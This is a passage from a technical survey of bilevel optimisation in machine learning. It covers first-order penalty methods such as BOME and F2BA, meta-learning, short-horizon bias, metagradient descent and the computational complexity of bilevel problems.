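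The squared inner gradient $\|\nabla_y g\|^2$ is a more obvious penalty, since it is also zero at the inner solution. But its gradient in $y$ is $2H\nabla_y g$, which brings back the Hessian, and it can also create false solutions. Shen, Xiao and Chen (2023), in *On Penalty-based Bilevel Gradient Descent Method*, give an example without an outer variable, where $f=\sin^2(y-\tfrac{2\pi}{3})$ and $g=y^2+2\sin^2y$. The derivative of $g$ is zero only at $y=0$, so this is the only solution. With the squared-gradient penalty, $y=2\pi/3$ is a local minimum for every penalty weight, because $f$ is zero there and the squared derivative of $g$ has a local minimum of about 6. Gradient descent can therefore get stuck at that point. With the value gap as the penalty, it can't get stuck there, because $g$ has a slope of about 2.5, and in their test gradient descent reached the correct solution.

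### A hypergradient from first derivatives

Let $y_\lambda(x)$ be the minimiser of $L_\lambda$ for fixed $x$. Since $g^*(x)$ doesn't contain $y$, this is just the minimiser of $f+\lambda g$. Write $L^*_\lambda(x)=L_\lambda(x,y_\lambda(x))$. When we differentiate it, the movement of $y_\lambda$ drops out for the same reason as before, leaving

$$\nabla L^*_\lambda(x)=\nabla_x f(x,y_\lambda)+\lambda\big[\nabla_x g(x,y_\lambda)-\nabla_x g(x,y^*)\big].$$

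To see why this approximates the hypergradient, start from the condition that defines $y_\lambda$, which is $\nabla_y f+\lambda\nabla_y g=0$. For large $\lambda$, $y_\lambda$ is close to $y^*$, and expanding $\nabla_y g$ around $y^*$ gives

$$y_\lambda-y^*\approx-\frac1\lambda H^{-1}\nabla_y f.$$

The bracket is then roughly $\nabla^2_{xy}g\,(y_\lambda-y^*)$, and multiplying by $\lambda$ gives $-\nabla^2_{xy}g\,H^{-1}\nabla_y f$, the second term of the exact hypergradient. Optimising $f+\lambda g$ therefore replaces the linear solve, because multiplying the difference between the two trained copies by $-\lambda$ gives approximately the vector $v$ that conjugate gradients or the Neumann series would have computed.

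The formula has a simple meaning in data weighting. Suppose $g=\sum_i x_i\ell_i(y)$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on data source $i$ and $x_i$ is its weight, and $f$ is the held-out loss. The estimate for source $i$ is then $\lambda\big[\ell_i(y_\lambda)-\ell_i(y^*)\big]$. If adjusting the model slightly to fit the held-out data better makes it fit source $i$ worse, the estimate is positive, and gradient descent lowers that source's weight.

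In the small example at $x=0$, the first copy settles at $y^*=1$ and the second at $y_\lambda=(\lambda+\tfrac12)/(\lambda+1)$. The estimate is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(y_\lambda^2-1)$, and the true hypergradient is −0.5.

| $\lambda$ | $y_\lambda$ | Estimate | Curvature of $f+\lambda g$ in $y$ | Curvature of $L^*_\lambda$ in $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9545 | −0.444 | 11 | 1.72 |
| 100 | 0.9950 | −0.494 | 101 | 1.97 |
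| 1,000 | 0.9995 | −0.4994 | 1,001 | 2.00 |

Each tenfold increase in $\lambda$ cuts the error to about a tenth. *A Fully First-Order Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (Kwon, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in general, the error is at most a constant divided by $\lambda$ when $g$ is strongly convex in $y$ and both objectives are smooth enough.

### The algorithm

The algorithm keeps two copies of the inner variable, $y$ and $z$. The version below is F2BA, from Chen, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Near-Optimal Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with Fully First-Order Oracles*. Each round has three steps:

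1. Take $K$ gradient steps on $g(x,z)$ in $z$, which moves $z$ towards $y^*(x)$.
2. Take $K$ gradient steps on $f(x,y)+\lambda g(x,y)$ in $y$, which moves $y$ towards $y_\lambda(x)$.
3. Update $x$ by a step of size $\eta_x$ against $\nabla_x f(x,y)+\lambda\big[\nabla_x g(x,y)-\nabla_x g(x,z)\big]$.

The next round starts from the current $y$ and $z$, so the copies only have to adjust to a small change in their target. In the small example, with $\lambda=100$, $\eta_x=0.5$ and both copies fully trained, the first round moves $x$ from 0 to about 0.247 and lowers $\phi$ from 0.125 to 0.046.

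The loop uses no Hessian-vector products and doesn't store the training path, but it needs a second copy of the model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the copy takes another 16 gigabytes, plus whatever its optimiser stores.

### What a large penalty weight costs

For most problems no finite $\lambda$ gives the exact solution. The gap $g-g^*$ is at its minimum of zero wherever the constraint holds, so its gradient is zero there as well, and no finite multiple of it can balance a nonzero gradient of $f$. The penalised solution therefore always gives up a little inner optimality in exchange for a better $f$. (The small example is an exception, because its best $x$ brings $f$ to its lowest possible value, where the gradient of $f$ is zero too. Every $\lambda$ then gives the right $x$, and the bias only affects the route there.)

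So $\lambda$ should be large, but a large $\lambda$ makes the estimate sensitive to errors because it multiplies a small difference. Suppose $z$ stops at 0.99 instead of 1 in the small example. With $\lambda=10$ the estimate changes from −0.444 to −0.345, which is still usable. With $\lambda=100$ it changes from −0.494 to +0.501, so gradient descent would move $x$ in the wrong direction. In their analysis, Kwon and colleagues therefore balance the errors by having those in $y$ and $z$ shrink like $1/\lambda^2$. Errors that the two copies share have much less effect. If both were 0.01 too low at $\lambda=100$, the estimate would change by only about 0.005.

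Noise from sampling training data is amplified in the same way. Noise in the gradient of $g$ is multiplied by $\lambda$ in the estimate, so its variance grows as $\lambda^2$. Keeping the variance constant when $\lambda$ rises from 10 to 100 therefore requires batches 100 times as large. The batch size in Chen, Ma and Zhang's main stochastic result grows at this rate, but their modified version needs much smaller batches.

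Step sizes are the other constraint. The fourth column of the table shows that the curvature in $y$ grows with $\lambda$, and gradient descent diverges if its step size exceeds two divided by the curvature. The step size in $y$ must therefore shrink like $1/\lambda$. This does little harm by itself, because the gradient of $\lambda g$ grows by the same factor and the copy moves about as far per step as before. However, the early penalty methods tied the step size in $x$ to the step size in $y$, so a large $\lambda$ made the outer variable move very slowly.

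### From BOME to F2BA

Researchers had studied the value-function reformulation since at least 1990, mostly as a theoretical tool. BOME, a 2022 algorithm by Ye and colleagues, made it practical for deep learning. It runs ten gradient steps on $g$ from the current $y$, treats the result as a constant $z$, and then updates $x$ and $y$ together. At each update, it sets $\lambda$ just large enough to make the gap shrink at a set rate, or to zero if following $f$ alone would already do that.

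Replacing unrolling with BOME raised final average accuracy from 78.4% to 80.7% on a sequence of digit-recognition tasks where the network must not forget the earlier ones. BOME's convergence guarantee is less satisfying, because it covers a measure that combines the gap with the conflict between the gradients of $f$ and $g$, and does not directly bound the hypergradient.

Kwon and colleagues supplied that bound in January 2023 with F2SA, which starts with a moderate $\lambda$ and increases it during training. If $\lambda$ grows too slowly, the bias persists, and if it grows too fast, the steps become tiny. With exact gradients, F2SA needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-3}$ gradient evaluations to bring the norm of the hypergradient below $\epsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, whereas methods that use Hessian-vector products need $\epsilon^{-2}$. Making the hypergradient ten times smaller therefore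 takes roughly a thousand times the work with F2SA and a hundred times with those methods. Kwon and colleagues conjectured that this gap was fundamental.

Their experiment was more favourable to F2SA. They trained a digit classifier on 19,000 examples, some with random labels, and chose the examples' weights to improve the classifier's performance on 1,000 correctly labelled ones. F2SA did at least as well as a method that uses second derivatives, and better with small batches. They suspect that sampling noise is worse in Hessians than in gradients.

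Shen and colleagues studied when solving the penalised problem also solves the original one. They show that the two problems' global solutions correspond approximately under conditions that don't require $g$ to be convex, and that local solutions do too under further conditions. The necessary $\lambda$ grows like $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the accuracy. The small example at $x=0$ follows this pattern. Its remaining inner gap is about $1/(8\lambda^2)$, so making the gap a hundred times smaller requires a $\lambda$ ten times larger.

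Chen, Ma and Zhang refuted the conjecture with F2BA, a few months after F2SA appeared. They noticed that although $L_\lambda(x,y)$ becomes steeper as $\lambda$ grows, $L^*_\lambda(x)$ does not, because it converges to $\phi(x)$. The table shows this in its last column, where the curvature in $x$ approaches 2, the curvature of $\phi$, while the curvature in $y$ goes from 11 to 1,001. The step in $x$ can therefore stay the same size however large $\lambda$ is. With separate step sizes and a fixed $\lambda$ of order $1/\epsilon$, F2BA needs about $\epsilon^{-2}$ gradient evaluations, the same as the second-derivative methods. In *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization*, Chen and colleagues extend this rate to inner problems that satisfy only the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which allows several minima.

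When the gradients of both objectives are noisy, the stochastic version of F2BA still needs more evaluations than the best methods that use Hessian-vector products, about $\epsilon^{-6}$ compared with $\epsilon^{-4}$. The comparison isn't quite fair, since those methods also assume unbiased estimates of the second derivatives with bounded noise.

The experiments with F2BA mostly support using two step sizes. In one test, Chen, Ma and Zhang used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and 52,000 instruction examples. They replaced some of the training answers with empty strings, and the outer problem set one weight for the intact data and another for the damaged data. F2BA's stochastic version learned to discard the damaged data much faster than F2SA or Shen and colleagues' method. This is an easy version of data selection, with only two weights to learn and an obvious right answer.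 Chen, Ma and Zhang did not compare F2BA with second-derivative methods because Hessian-vector products were difficult to obtain when training across several GPUs. That difficulty is a practical argument for penalty methods.

In a second test, on the newsgroup classifier with about 100,000 penalty weights, F2BA beat implicit differentiation, which did badly. Chen, Ma and Zhang attribute its poor performance to a nearly singular Hessian. Grazzi and colleagues got good results with conjugate gradients on a very similar task, but they used 50 inner steps, whereas every method in this test used 10. The two results suggest that implicit differentiation performs worse when the inner training is short, though the set-ups also differ in other ways.

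*Faster Gradient Methods for Highly-Smooth Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2025) refines the estimate by training one copy on $g+\nu f$ and the other on $g-\nu f$, where $\nu$ corresponds to $1/\lambda$, and taking half the difference. This still requires two copies, but the leading errors on the two sides cancel if the objectives are smooth enough. In the small example, $\nu=0.1$ gives −0.508 and $\nu=0.01$ gives −0.50008, compared with −0.444 and −0.494 from the one-sided estimate. *Bridging Constraints and Stochasticity* (2025) extends the estimate to inner problems with linear constraints, but tests it only on toy quadratic problems.

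Researchers have also applied penalty methods to models much larger than GPT-2. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a BOME-style method on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which had become overconfident after training on human preferences. The outer variables rescale and shift the model's score for each vocabulary item inside the training loss, and the outer objective rewards less concentrated predictions on held-out inputs. They report well-calibrated models, with the clearest advantage on questions from outside the training domain.

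These methods don't make it easier to train neural networks to a true minimum. If $z$ settles in a poor local minimum, the algorithm measures the gap from the wrong baseline. If $y$ and $z$ settle in different local minima, $\lambda$ multiplies a difference that has little to do with $x$. BOME partly avoids this by starting $z$ from the current $y$. For nonconvex $g$, its theory therefore guarantees only that $y$ is near the local minimum that gradient descent would reach from $y$.

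### Nested loops and single loops

F2BA is a *nested-loop* method, meaning it takes $K$ inner steps for every outer update. In theory $K$ grows only with the logarithm of $\lambda$, but it also grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of $g$. A *single-loop* method takes one step in each variable per iteration. Since $y$ and $z$ don't converge between updates of $x$, $x$ has to change slowly enough for them to stay close to their minimisers.

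For F2SA, Kwon and colleagues' condition limits the ratio of the outer step's relative size to the number of inner steps. One can therefore train the copies for longer and keep larger outer steps, or take a single inner step and shrink the outer one. Taking a single inner step doesn't necessarily reduce the total work. *Beyond Value Functions* (2025) analyses a single-loop F2SA without momentum using an outer step of order $1/\lambda$, which gives up the advantage that F2BA gained from separate step sizes. Momentum, a running average of past gradients, can help but takes extra memory.

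Ye and colleagues found that one inner step worked well in many of their tests, although their proof requires the number of inner steps to grow with the length of the run. Chen, Ma and Zhang left a single-loop version of F2BA to future work.

### Seeing only the inner solution

Penalty methods still need the gradient of $g$. A designer who uses an outside training service may not have it, because the service returns a trained model without revealing its loss or optimiser. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) presents LeGo-BiO, a method for this situation. It assumes that the designer can differentiate $f$ but knows nothing about $g$ except an approximate solution $\bar y(x)$ for any $x$ they submit.

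LeGo-BiO estimates the missing response by finite differences. For outer variable $j$, it takes the previous $x$, changes only that variable by an amount $\delta_j$, requests a new solution and computes

$$\frac{\partial\bar y}{\partial x_j}\approx\frac{\bar y(x+\delta_je_j)-\bar y(x)}{\delta_j},$$

where $e_j$ is the vector with 1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. The size of $\delta_j$ comes from the variable's own most recent update. The dot product of this estimate with $\nabla_y f$, plus the direct derivative of $f$ in $x_j$, gives the $j$th component of the hypergradient. Changing all the variables at once would reveal only their combined effect.

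In the small example, moving $x$ from 0 to 0.01 changes the returned solution from 1 to 0.9901. The estimated response is −0.990, and multiplying it by $\nabla_y f=0.490$ at the new point gives −0.485, close to the exact hypergradient there of −0.480. But if the second solution were 0.01 too high, the estimated response would be close to zero, because dividing by a small $\delta_j$ amplifies training error, much as a large $\lambda$ does. The convergence proof limits this amplification by assuming that $\bar y$ changes smoothly with $x$, which is doubtful for a service that shuffles its data differently on every run. Under that assumption, with a unique inner solution and a condition similar to Polyak–Łojasiewicz, the average squared hypergradient falls like $1/T$ over $T$ sweeps if the returned solutions improve quickly enough. If their error stays at a fixed size, the proof only guarantees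 that the average falls to a level proportional to the squared error times the number of outer variables.

LeGo-BiO solves the inner problem $m+1$ times in one sweep over $m$ outer variables, and each solution takes a training run. The crude method of perturbing each variable and measuring $f$ takes the same number of runs, but LeGo-BiO is more accurate because it uses the exact gradients of $f$ and estimates only the model's response.

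Qiu and colleagues test it on three tasks, with standard optimisers standing in for the hidden procedure:

| Task | Outer variables | Inner solutions per full sweep | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning features for a digit classifier | 60,856 | 60,857 | Training loss similar to BOME's and to the better of the second-derivative methods |
| Training an image classifier against attacks | 11,172,170 | 11,172,171 | 77.2% accuracy on clean images and 39.1% under attack, compared with 76.0% and 39.8% for the best rival |
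| Weighting fine-tuning data for Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 3 | Training loss similar to that of three second-derivative methods |

On the digit task, less accurate inner solutions slowed LeGo-BiO down but hardly changed its final loss. The results are competitive, but it is unclear how the first two experiments fit the stated amount of computation, since a full sweep of the second would take more than 11 million attacks. Qiu and colleagues recommend full sweeps only for a moderate number of outer variables. They leave to future work a version that needs less computation because it samples a few variables at a time.

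The language-model task is the most relevant to alignment and the least demanding. One weight applied to the responses people had preferred in a set of human comparisons, and the other to those they had rejected. The validation set contained only preferred responses, so the right direction for the weights was known in advance. LeGo-BiO also needs the fine-tuned parameters to compute $\nabla_y f$, so access to a model's answers alone would not be enough.

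## What have hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning shown?

In hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning, the outer objective is the loss on held-out data, so the results mostly show how well bilevel methods optimise. Using hypergradients makes it possible to tune far more outer variables than trial and error can, but even an exact hypergradient is sometimes useless.

### From a few settings to millions

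The outer objective in hyperparameter tuning is the *validation loss*, and the usual ways of minimising it use no gradients. Grid search tries every combination of a few values per setting, and random search samples combinations. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next combination. These methods all use a single number from each training run, its validation loss. A grid with ten values for each of six settings takes a million runs, and *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* put the practical limit of model-based search at 10 to 20 settings.

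A hypergradient gives one number per hyperparameter. In their 2015 paper, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams used it to tune 800 learning rates at once, with separate rates for the weights and biases of each of four layers at each of 100 training steps. They also gave each of the 7,840 weights in a digit classifier its own penalty. In another experiment, they treated each pixel as a hyperparameter and learned a training set of ten images, starting from blank ones. These were proofs of concept on small networks.

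Pedregosa (2016), in *Hyperparameter optimization with approximate gradient*, compared a hypergradient method with gradient-free search. His algorithm tightens its error tolerance at each outer step, for example by 10%, and starts each inner solve from the previous solution. The experiments tuned only one or two hyperparameters, the setting where grid search is strongest, yet the algorithm was still the fastest to reach a low loss on fresh data for two of three datasets. Optimising the validation loss more closely than to within about 1% of its best value did not visibly improve results on fresh data.

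Lorraine and colleagues then increased the number of tuned settings from thousands to millions. One of their tests used an LSTM, an older kind of language model, with 13 million parameters. The settings controlled the strength of regularisation, which mostly worked by randomly switching off parts of the network. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | Settings tuned | Test perplexity | Time in seconds |
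|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 7 | 94.58 | 100,000 |
| Random search | 7 | 81.46 | 100,000 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 7 | 69.29 | 100,000 |
| No tuning, new starting values | 0 | 71.91 | 18,500 |
| Hypergradients | 7 | 66.40 | 18,500 |
| Hypergradients | 1,691,951 | 66.14 | 18,500 |

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of hypergradients, because Lorraine and colleagues also chose better starting values, which beat grid and random search without any tuning. Tuning 1.7 million hyperparameters instead of seven improved perplexity by only 0.26.

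Tuning many hyperparameters can overfit the validation data. Lorraine and colleagues tuned a separate penalty for each of more than 50 million weights, using 50 training images and 50 validation images. Their model reached 100% accuracy on both sets but did much worse on test images. They recommend using a larger validation set when there are many hyperparameters, then retraining on all the data with the tuned values. This advice is harder to follow when the outer data are human judgements.

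### Learning where to start

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, a method that learns initial parameters from which a model can pick up a new task in a few gradient steps. The outer variable $x$ is the shared starting point, and each task $i$ has its own adapted parameters $y_i$. One round of MAML works as follows:

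1. Sample several tasks, such as telling apart different sets of objects from a few pictures of each.
2. For each task, start from $x$ and take one or a few gradient steps on its training loss $\ell_i$. With one step, $y_i=x-\alpha\nabla\ell_i(x)$.
3. Measure the loss $\tilde\ell_i(y_i)$ on other examples from the same task.
4. Update $x$ to reduce the sum of these losses.

Because the derivative of $y_i$ with respect to $x$ is $I-\alpha H_i$, where $H_i$ is the Hessian of $\ell_i$ at $x$, each task contributes the gradient

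$$(I-\alpha H_i)\,\nabla\tilde\ell_i(y_i).$$

The *first-order* shortcut replaces $I-\alpha H_i$ with $I$. It computes the gradient at the adapted parameters and applies it to the starting point, which avoids the Hessian-vector product.

Two one-parameter tasks show how much this matters. Task A has loss $\tfrac12y^2$ and task B has loss $0.1(y-1)^2$, and for simplicity each task uses the same loss in steps 2 and 3. With $\alpha=0.5$, one step removes half of the distance to A's target but only a tenth of the distance to B's. Ordinary training on both tasks together gives $x=0.17$, MAML gives 0.39, and the shortcut gives 0.26. MAML's value is closer to B's target because adaptation helps less with B. After adaptation, the combined losses are 0.060, 0.049 and 0.053 respectively, so in this case the shortcut achieves about two thirds of MAML's improvement over ordinary training.

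*On Training Implicit Meta-Learning With Applications to Inductive Weighing in Consistency Regularization* (2023) describes MAML as unstable, sensitive to the network's architecture and in need of heavy tuning. Adapting for many steps is also impractical, partly because backpropagation has to store the optimisation path and partly because the starting point has less effect on the result as the steps add up. In task A, each step halves the effect of $x$ on $y$, so after 20 steps only about a millionth of it remains.

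*Implicit MAML*, from Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, solves both problems by tying the adapted parameters to the starting point:

$$g_i(x,y)=\ell_i(y)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|y-x\|^2.$$

Implicit differentiation normally can't tune initial parameters, but here it can, because $x$ appears in the inner objective. The Hessian of $g_i$ in $y$ is $H_i+\mu I$ and the mixed derivative is $-\mu I$, so the implicit formula gives

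$$\frac{dy_i^*}{dx}=\left(I+\frac1\mu H_i\right)^{-1},$$

with $H_i$ now evaluated at the adapted parameters. As with other implicit methods, there is no path to store, and the inner optimiser doesn't even have to be differentiable. Rajeswaran and colleagues prove that the memory needed doesn't grow with the number of adaptation steps, and report better results on standard tests of learning image categories from a few examples.

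The theory requires $g_i$ to be strongly convex, so $\mu$ must outweigh any negative curvature in the task's loss. But a large $\mu$ keeps the model close to its starting point, which limits how much it can learn. *Learning with Limited Samples* (2022) shows that replacing $\ell_i$ with its linear approximation at $x$ turns the implicit version back into MAML with a single gradient step of size $1/\mu$.

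### Exploding hypergradients

Long unrolls can make gradients explode as well as vanish. Reverse-mode unrolling multiplies a vector by $I-\alpha H$ for every training step. In a direction where the curvature is negative or greater than $2/\alpha$, each multiplication makes the vector's component larger. At 10% growth per step, the component would grow more than $10^{41}$-fold after 1,000 steps, a factor too large for 32-bit floating point to represent.

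A hypergradient can become useless well before it overflows. At high learning rates, training can be chaotic, so a tiny change in a setting leads to a very different trained model. The final loss, plotted against the setting, then has many small, steep bumps on top of its overall trend. Maclaurin and colleagues showed this for a network with two hidden layers after only 50 training steps. When the learning rate was high, the gradient with respect to it was large and erratic. It was still the exact local slope, but it no longer indicated the overall trend in the loss. They partly avoided the problem by starting from small learning rates and stopping the outer optimisation when the hypergradient began to grow.

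### Short-horizon bias

Unrolling fewer steps keeps hypergradients stable, but the outer problem then favours settings that help within those few steps. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that this can lead to very poor learning rates.

One study began with a quadratic loss in 1,000 dimensions and noisy gradients, like those from training on random batches. In steep directions, the noise makes the parameters bounce around, and lowering the learning rate reduces the loss immediately by damping the bouncing. In shallow directions, progress is slow and needs a high learning rate for a long time. Choosing each learning rate to minimise the loss one step later therefore favours low rates, which reduce the loss quickly but never make much progress in the shallow directions.

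After 250 steps, the expected loss was 63.86 with a greedy schedule, 42.19 with the best constant settings, and 4.25 with a schedule optimised for the whole run. The optimised schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it. Without noise, the greedy schedule did as well as the optimised one, and Wu and colleagues prove that, without momentum, it is also optimal when all directions have the same curvature and noise. The greedy schedule therefore falls short only when there is both noise and uneven curvature, as there usually is in neural network training.

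The effect was also large in a real network. Wu and colleagues tuned the initial learning rate and decay rate for a digit classifier, using horizons from 100 to 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps of training, the settings tuned for 100 steps gave a training loss more than 1,000 times as high as those tuned for the full length, though the classification errors differed less. Removing the noise from the unrolled steps didn't help. When they adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead on a single repeated batch, the rate rose so high that training became unstable.

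MAML avoids the bias caused by short unrolls when it unrolls as many steps as the model will later take on a new task. When the outer variables affect a long training run, a short unroll optimises the wrong objective, but a long one may produce a meaningless gradient.

### Metagradient descent

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) address this dilemma by changing the training process so that long unrolls give useful gradients. They compute what they call the *metagradient*, the exact gradient of the final outcome through the steps of training, for models with up to 2 billion parameters.

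The REPLAY algorithm is reverse-mode unrolling with checkpoints at several levels. It divides training into $k$ segments and stores the state at the start of each. Working backwards, it reruns a segment when it needs the states inside, divides that segment into $k$ smaller ones, and so on. For $T$ steps, it stores on the order of $k\log_kT$ states and runs training $1+\log_kT$ times. With $k=10$ and 1,000 steps, that is about 30 stored states and four runs. The reruns must reproduce the original exactly, so the order of the data and all other randomness have to be fixed.

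When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training, the metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful. They therefore measure whether a training process is *metasmooth*, meaning roughly that its result changes steadily as the settings change. The test picks a random direction $v$ and a small distance $h$, and trains the model with settings $x$, $x+hv$ and $x+2hv$. Let $\delta_j$ be the change in parameter $j$ from the first model to the second, and $\delta_j'$ the change from the second to the third. The score is

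$$S=\frac{\sum_j|\delta_j+\delta_j'|\;\mathrm{sign}(\delta_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta_j')}{\sum_j|\delta_j+\delta_j'|}.$$

The score is 1 if every parameter keeps moving in the same direction, and lower if some turn back. For example, it is 0.8 if the parameters that turn back have 10% of the total weight. The test takes three training runs and no metagradients, so researchers can use it to choose between versions of a training process before optimising anything.

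Engstrom and colleagues improved an image classifier's smoothness score by making the network wider, normalising activations before each nonlinearity instead of after it, and scaling down the final output. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones, and metagradients were much more effective at changing their loss. For language models, the important choices were the learning rate and the small constant that keeps the optimiser from dividing by very small numbers.

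Their main application is data selection, where the outer variable is the number of copies of each example in the training set. These counts are whole numbers, so the loss has no derivative with respect to them. The method instead gives every example an extra weight of zero at one late training step and differentiates with respect to that weight. An example gains a copy if adding a little of it at that step would lower the loss on a set of target examples, and loses one if it would raise the loss. Each round updates the counts for a random part of the data and trains a new model.

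The metagradient is exact for the chosen step, but it only approximates an example's effect on the whole of training. In the language-model experiment, the chosen step came 150 steps before the end, so the derivative covers only the last 150 steps and some short-horizon bias could remain.

In DataComp-small, a competition to select training data for an image-and-text model from 12.8 million candidates, metagradient descent beat the previous best method by about as much as that method beat random selection. Its target examples came from the training portions of many of the competition's evaluation tasks, so they provided good information about the test.

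The language-model experiment fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2B by training a small set of added parameters. The candidate training examples were 270,679 instructions with answers. LESS is an earlier method that selects the examples it estimates to be most influential. BBH is a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Training data | BBH accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
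| Selected by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Selected by metagradient descent | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The MMLU result is more reliable than the BBH result. BBH had 920 test questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, as large as the gain. MMLU had 18,721 questions and a standard error of about 0.4 points. Engstrom and colleagues also saw signs of overfitting, since the method adjusted 270,679 counts to fit only 23 target examples for BBH and 57 for MMLU.

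The clearest result was an attack that used metagradient ascent to alter 1,000 of 40,000 training images, which reduced a classifier's test accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier method reduced it by less than one percentage point under the same constraints. The altered images also reduced the accuracy of a standard classifier that had not been made metasmooth, from 92.8% to 82.6%.

When used to tune a learning-rate schedule, 50 steps of metagradient descent from a poor, constant schedule matched the best of more than 1,000 schedules in a grid search. Comparing the number of steps with the number of schedules overstates the saving, because each metagradient takes as much compute as several training runs and the steps must happen one after another, while a grid search can run in parallel. Engstrom and colleagues advise against using their method to tune a few well-studied settings. It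 is more useful for problems with thousands or millions of outer variables, where a grid search is impossible.

### An outer loop that rewrites the search

Hypergradients also need outer variables that can vary continuously, which rules out changes to the code of a search procedure. Qu and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Autoresearch*, use a language model to make such changes. In the inner loop, the language model proposes a change to the training settings of a 50-million-parameter GPT model, trains the model for 300 seconds, and keeps the change if the validation loss falls. A strategy loop reviews the results every five trials and can freeze settings that seem unproductive. Every ten trials, an outer loop has the same language model read the search program and its results and write new code for choosing what to try.

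Each set-up had three runs of 30 trials. The table gives the change in validation loss, in bits per byte of text, from a starting value of about 1.1.

| Active parts | Three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inner loop only | −0.009, −0.008, −0.011 | −0.009 |
| Inner and strategy loops | 0.000, −0.010, −0.009 | −0.006 |
| All three loops | −0.065, −0.011, −0.058 | −0.045 |
| Inner and outer loops | −0.001, −0.063, −0.039 | −0.034 |

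The full system's average gain was five times that of the inner loop alone, but all four large gains in the table came from the same discovery, that a smaller batch size allows more training steps in 300 seconds. The language model tended to try larger batches first, and the strategy loop then froze the batch size, which also ruled out smaller batches. Qu and Lu credit the new search code with forcing the full system to explore other options, for example by blocking settings it had recently tried.

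The last row of the table weakens that explanation. Two of its runs also found smaller batches, even though the system had not successfully applied the code its outer loop wrote. If we count those runs as ordinary search, large gains occurred in two of nine runs without working outer code and in two of three with it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time.

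Qu and Lu call the system bilevel in a structural sense, and say that it doesn't solve the nested problem exactly. It has no hypergradient to indicate which change to the code would help, no equivalent of a stationary point to show that the search has finished, and no convergence guarantee. It adopts new search code if the code loads without an error, and doesn't first test whether it searches better. In a preliminary experiment, a loading bug made the system silently fall back on the original code every time.

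## When is a bilevel problem tractable?

Bilevel problems are intractable in general, even when both objectives are linear. The convergence guarantees described so far depend on assumptions about the inner objective, usually strong convexity. Ordinary convexity is not enough, and researchers have verified sufficient conditions only for special cases of neural-network training.

### Worst cases

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions, such as whether any $x$ brings $\phi(x)$ below a given value. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *NP* is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. An *NP-hard* question is at least as hard as everything in NP, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any such question.

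Computers can solve a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints, in polynomial time. Nesting one linear program inside another removes this guarantee. Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and the inner problem is to minimise $y$ subject to $y\ge x$ and $y\ge1-x$. The inner solution is the larger of $x$ and $1-x$. If the outer problem is to minimise $-y-0.1x$, then $\phi$ has a local minimum of −1 at $x=0$ and a better one of −1.1 at $x=1$. Fifty independent copies of this problem together have $2^{50}$ local minima. We can solve the copies one at a time, but constraints that link them can make the best combination very hard to find.

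Robert Jeroslow showed in 1985 that bilevel linear programs are NP-hard. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) proves that this holds even with a single outer variable and every variable between 0 and 1. In the proof, the inner problem extracts the base-3 digits of the outer variable $x$, so one number can encode any list of true-or-false choices. The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a local optimum for problems with one outer variable. Finding the global optimum becomes easy if the number of inner variables or inner constraints is fixed.

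Bolte and colleagues show that replacing the linear functions with polynomials of degree at most five makes bilevel problems $\Sigma_2^p$-hard, even when every inner variable lies between 0 and 1. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ is one level above NP. A question in NP has the form "is there an $x$ that passes this quick test?", while a question in $\Sigma_2^p$ has the form "is there an $x$ such that every $y$ passes this quick test?".

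Their proof uses a puzzle about sums. Given the numbers 1, 2 and 6, is there a whole number from 1 to 4 that no subset of them adds up to? The number 4 works, because the only possible sums are 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9. In the bilevel version, the outer problem is to choose a number $x$, and the inner problem is to find a subset that adds up to it. With three numbers there are only eight subsets to rule out, but with 100 there are about $10^{30}$, and there is no known short proof that none of them adds up to $x$. Checking a proposed $x$ therefore means solving a hard inner problem, whereas a proposed solution to an NP problem is easy to check. Complexity theorists generally believe that $\Sigma_2^p$ is strictly larger than NP, though they have not proved it.

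With integer variables, the difficulty comes mainly from the inner problem. Sugishita and Carvalho (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming*, prove that linear bilevel problems with integer variables are $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Fixing the number of outer variables doesn't change this, but fixing the number of inner variables puts the problem in NP.

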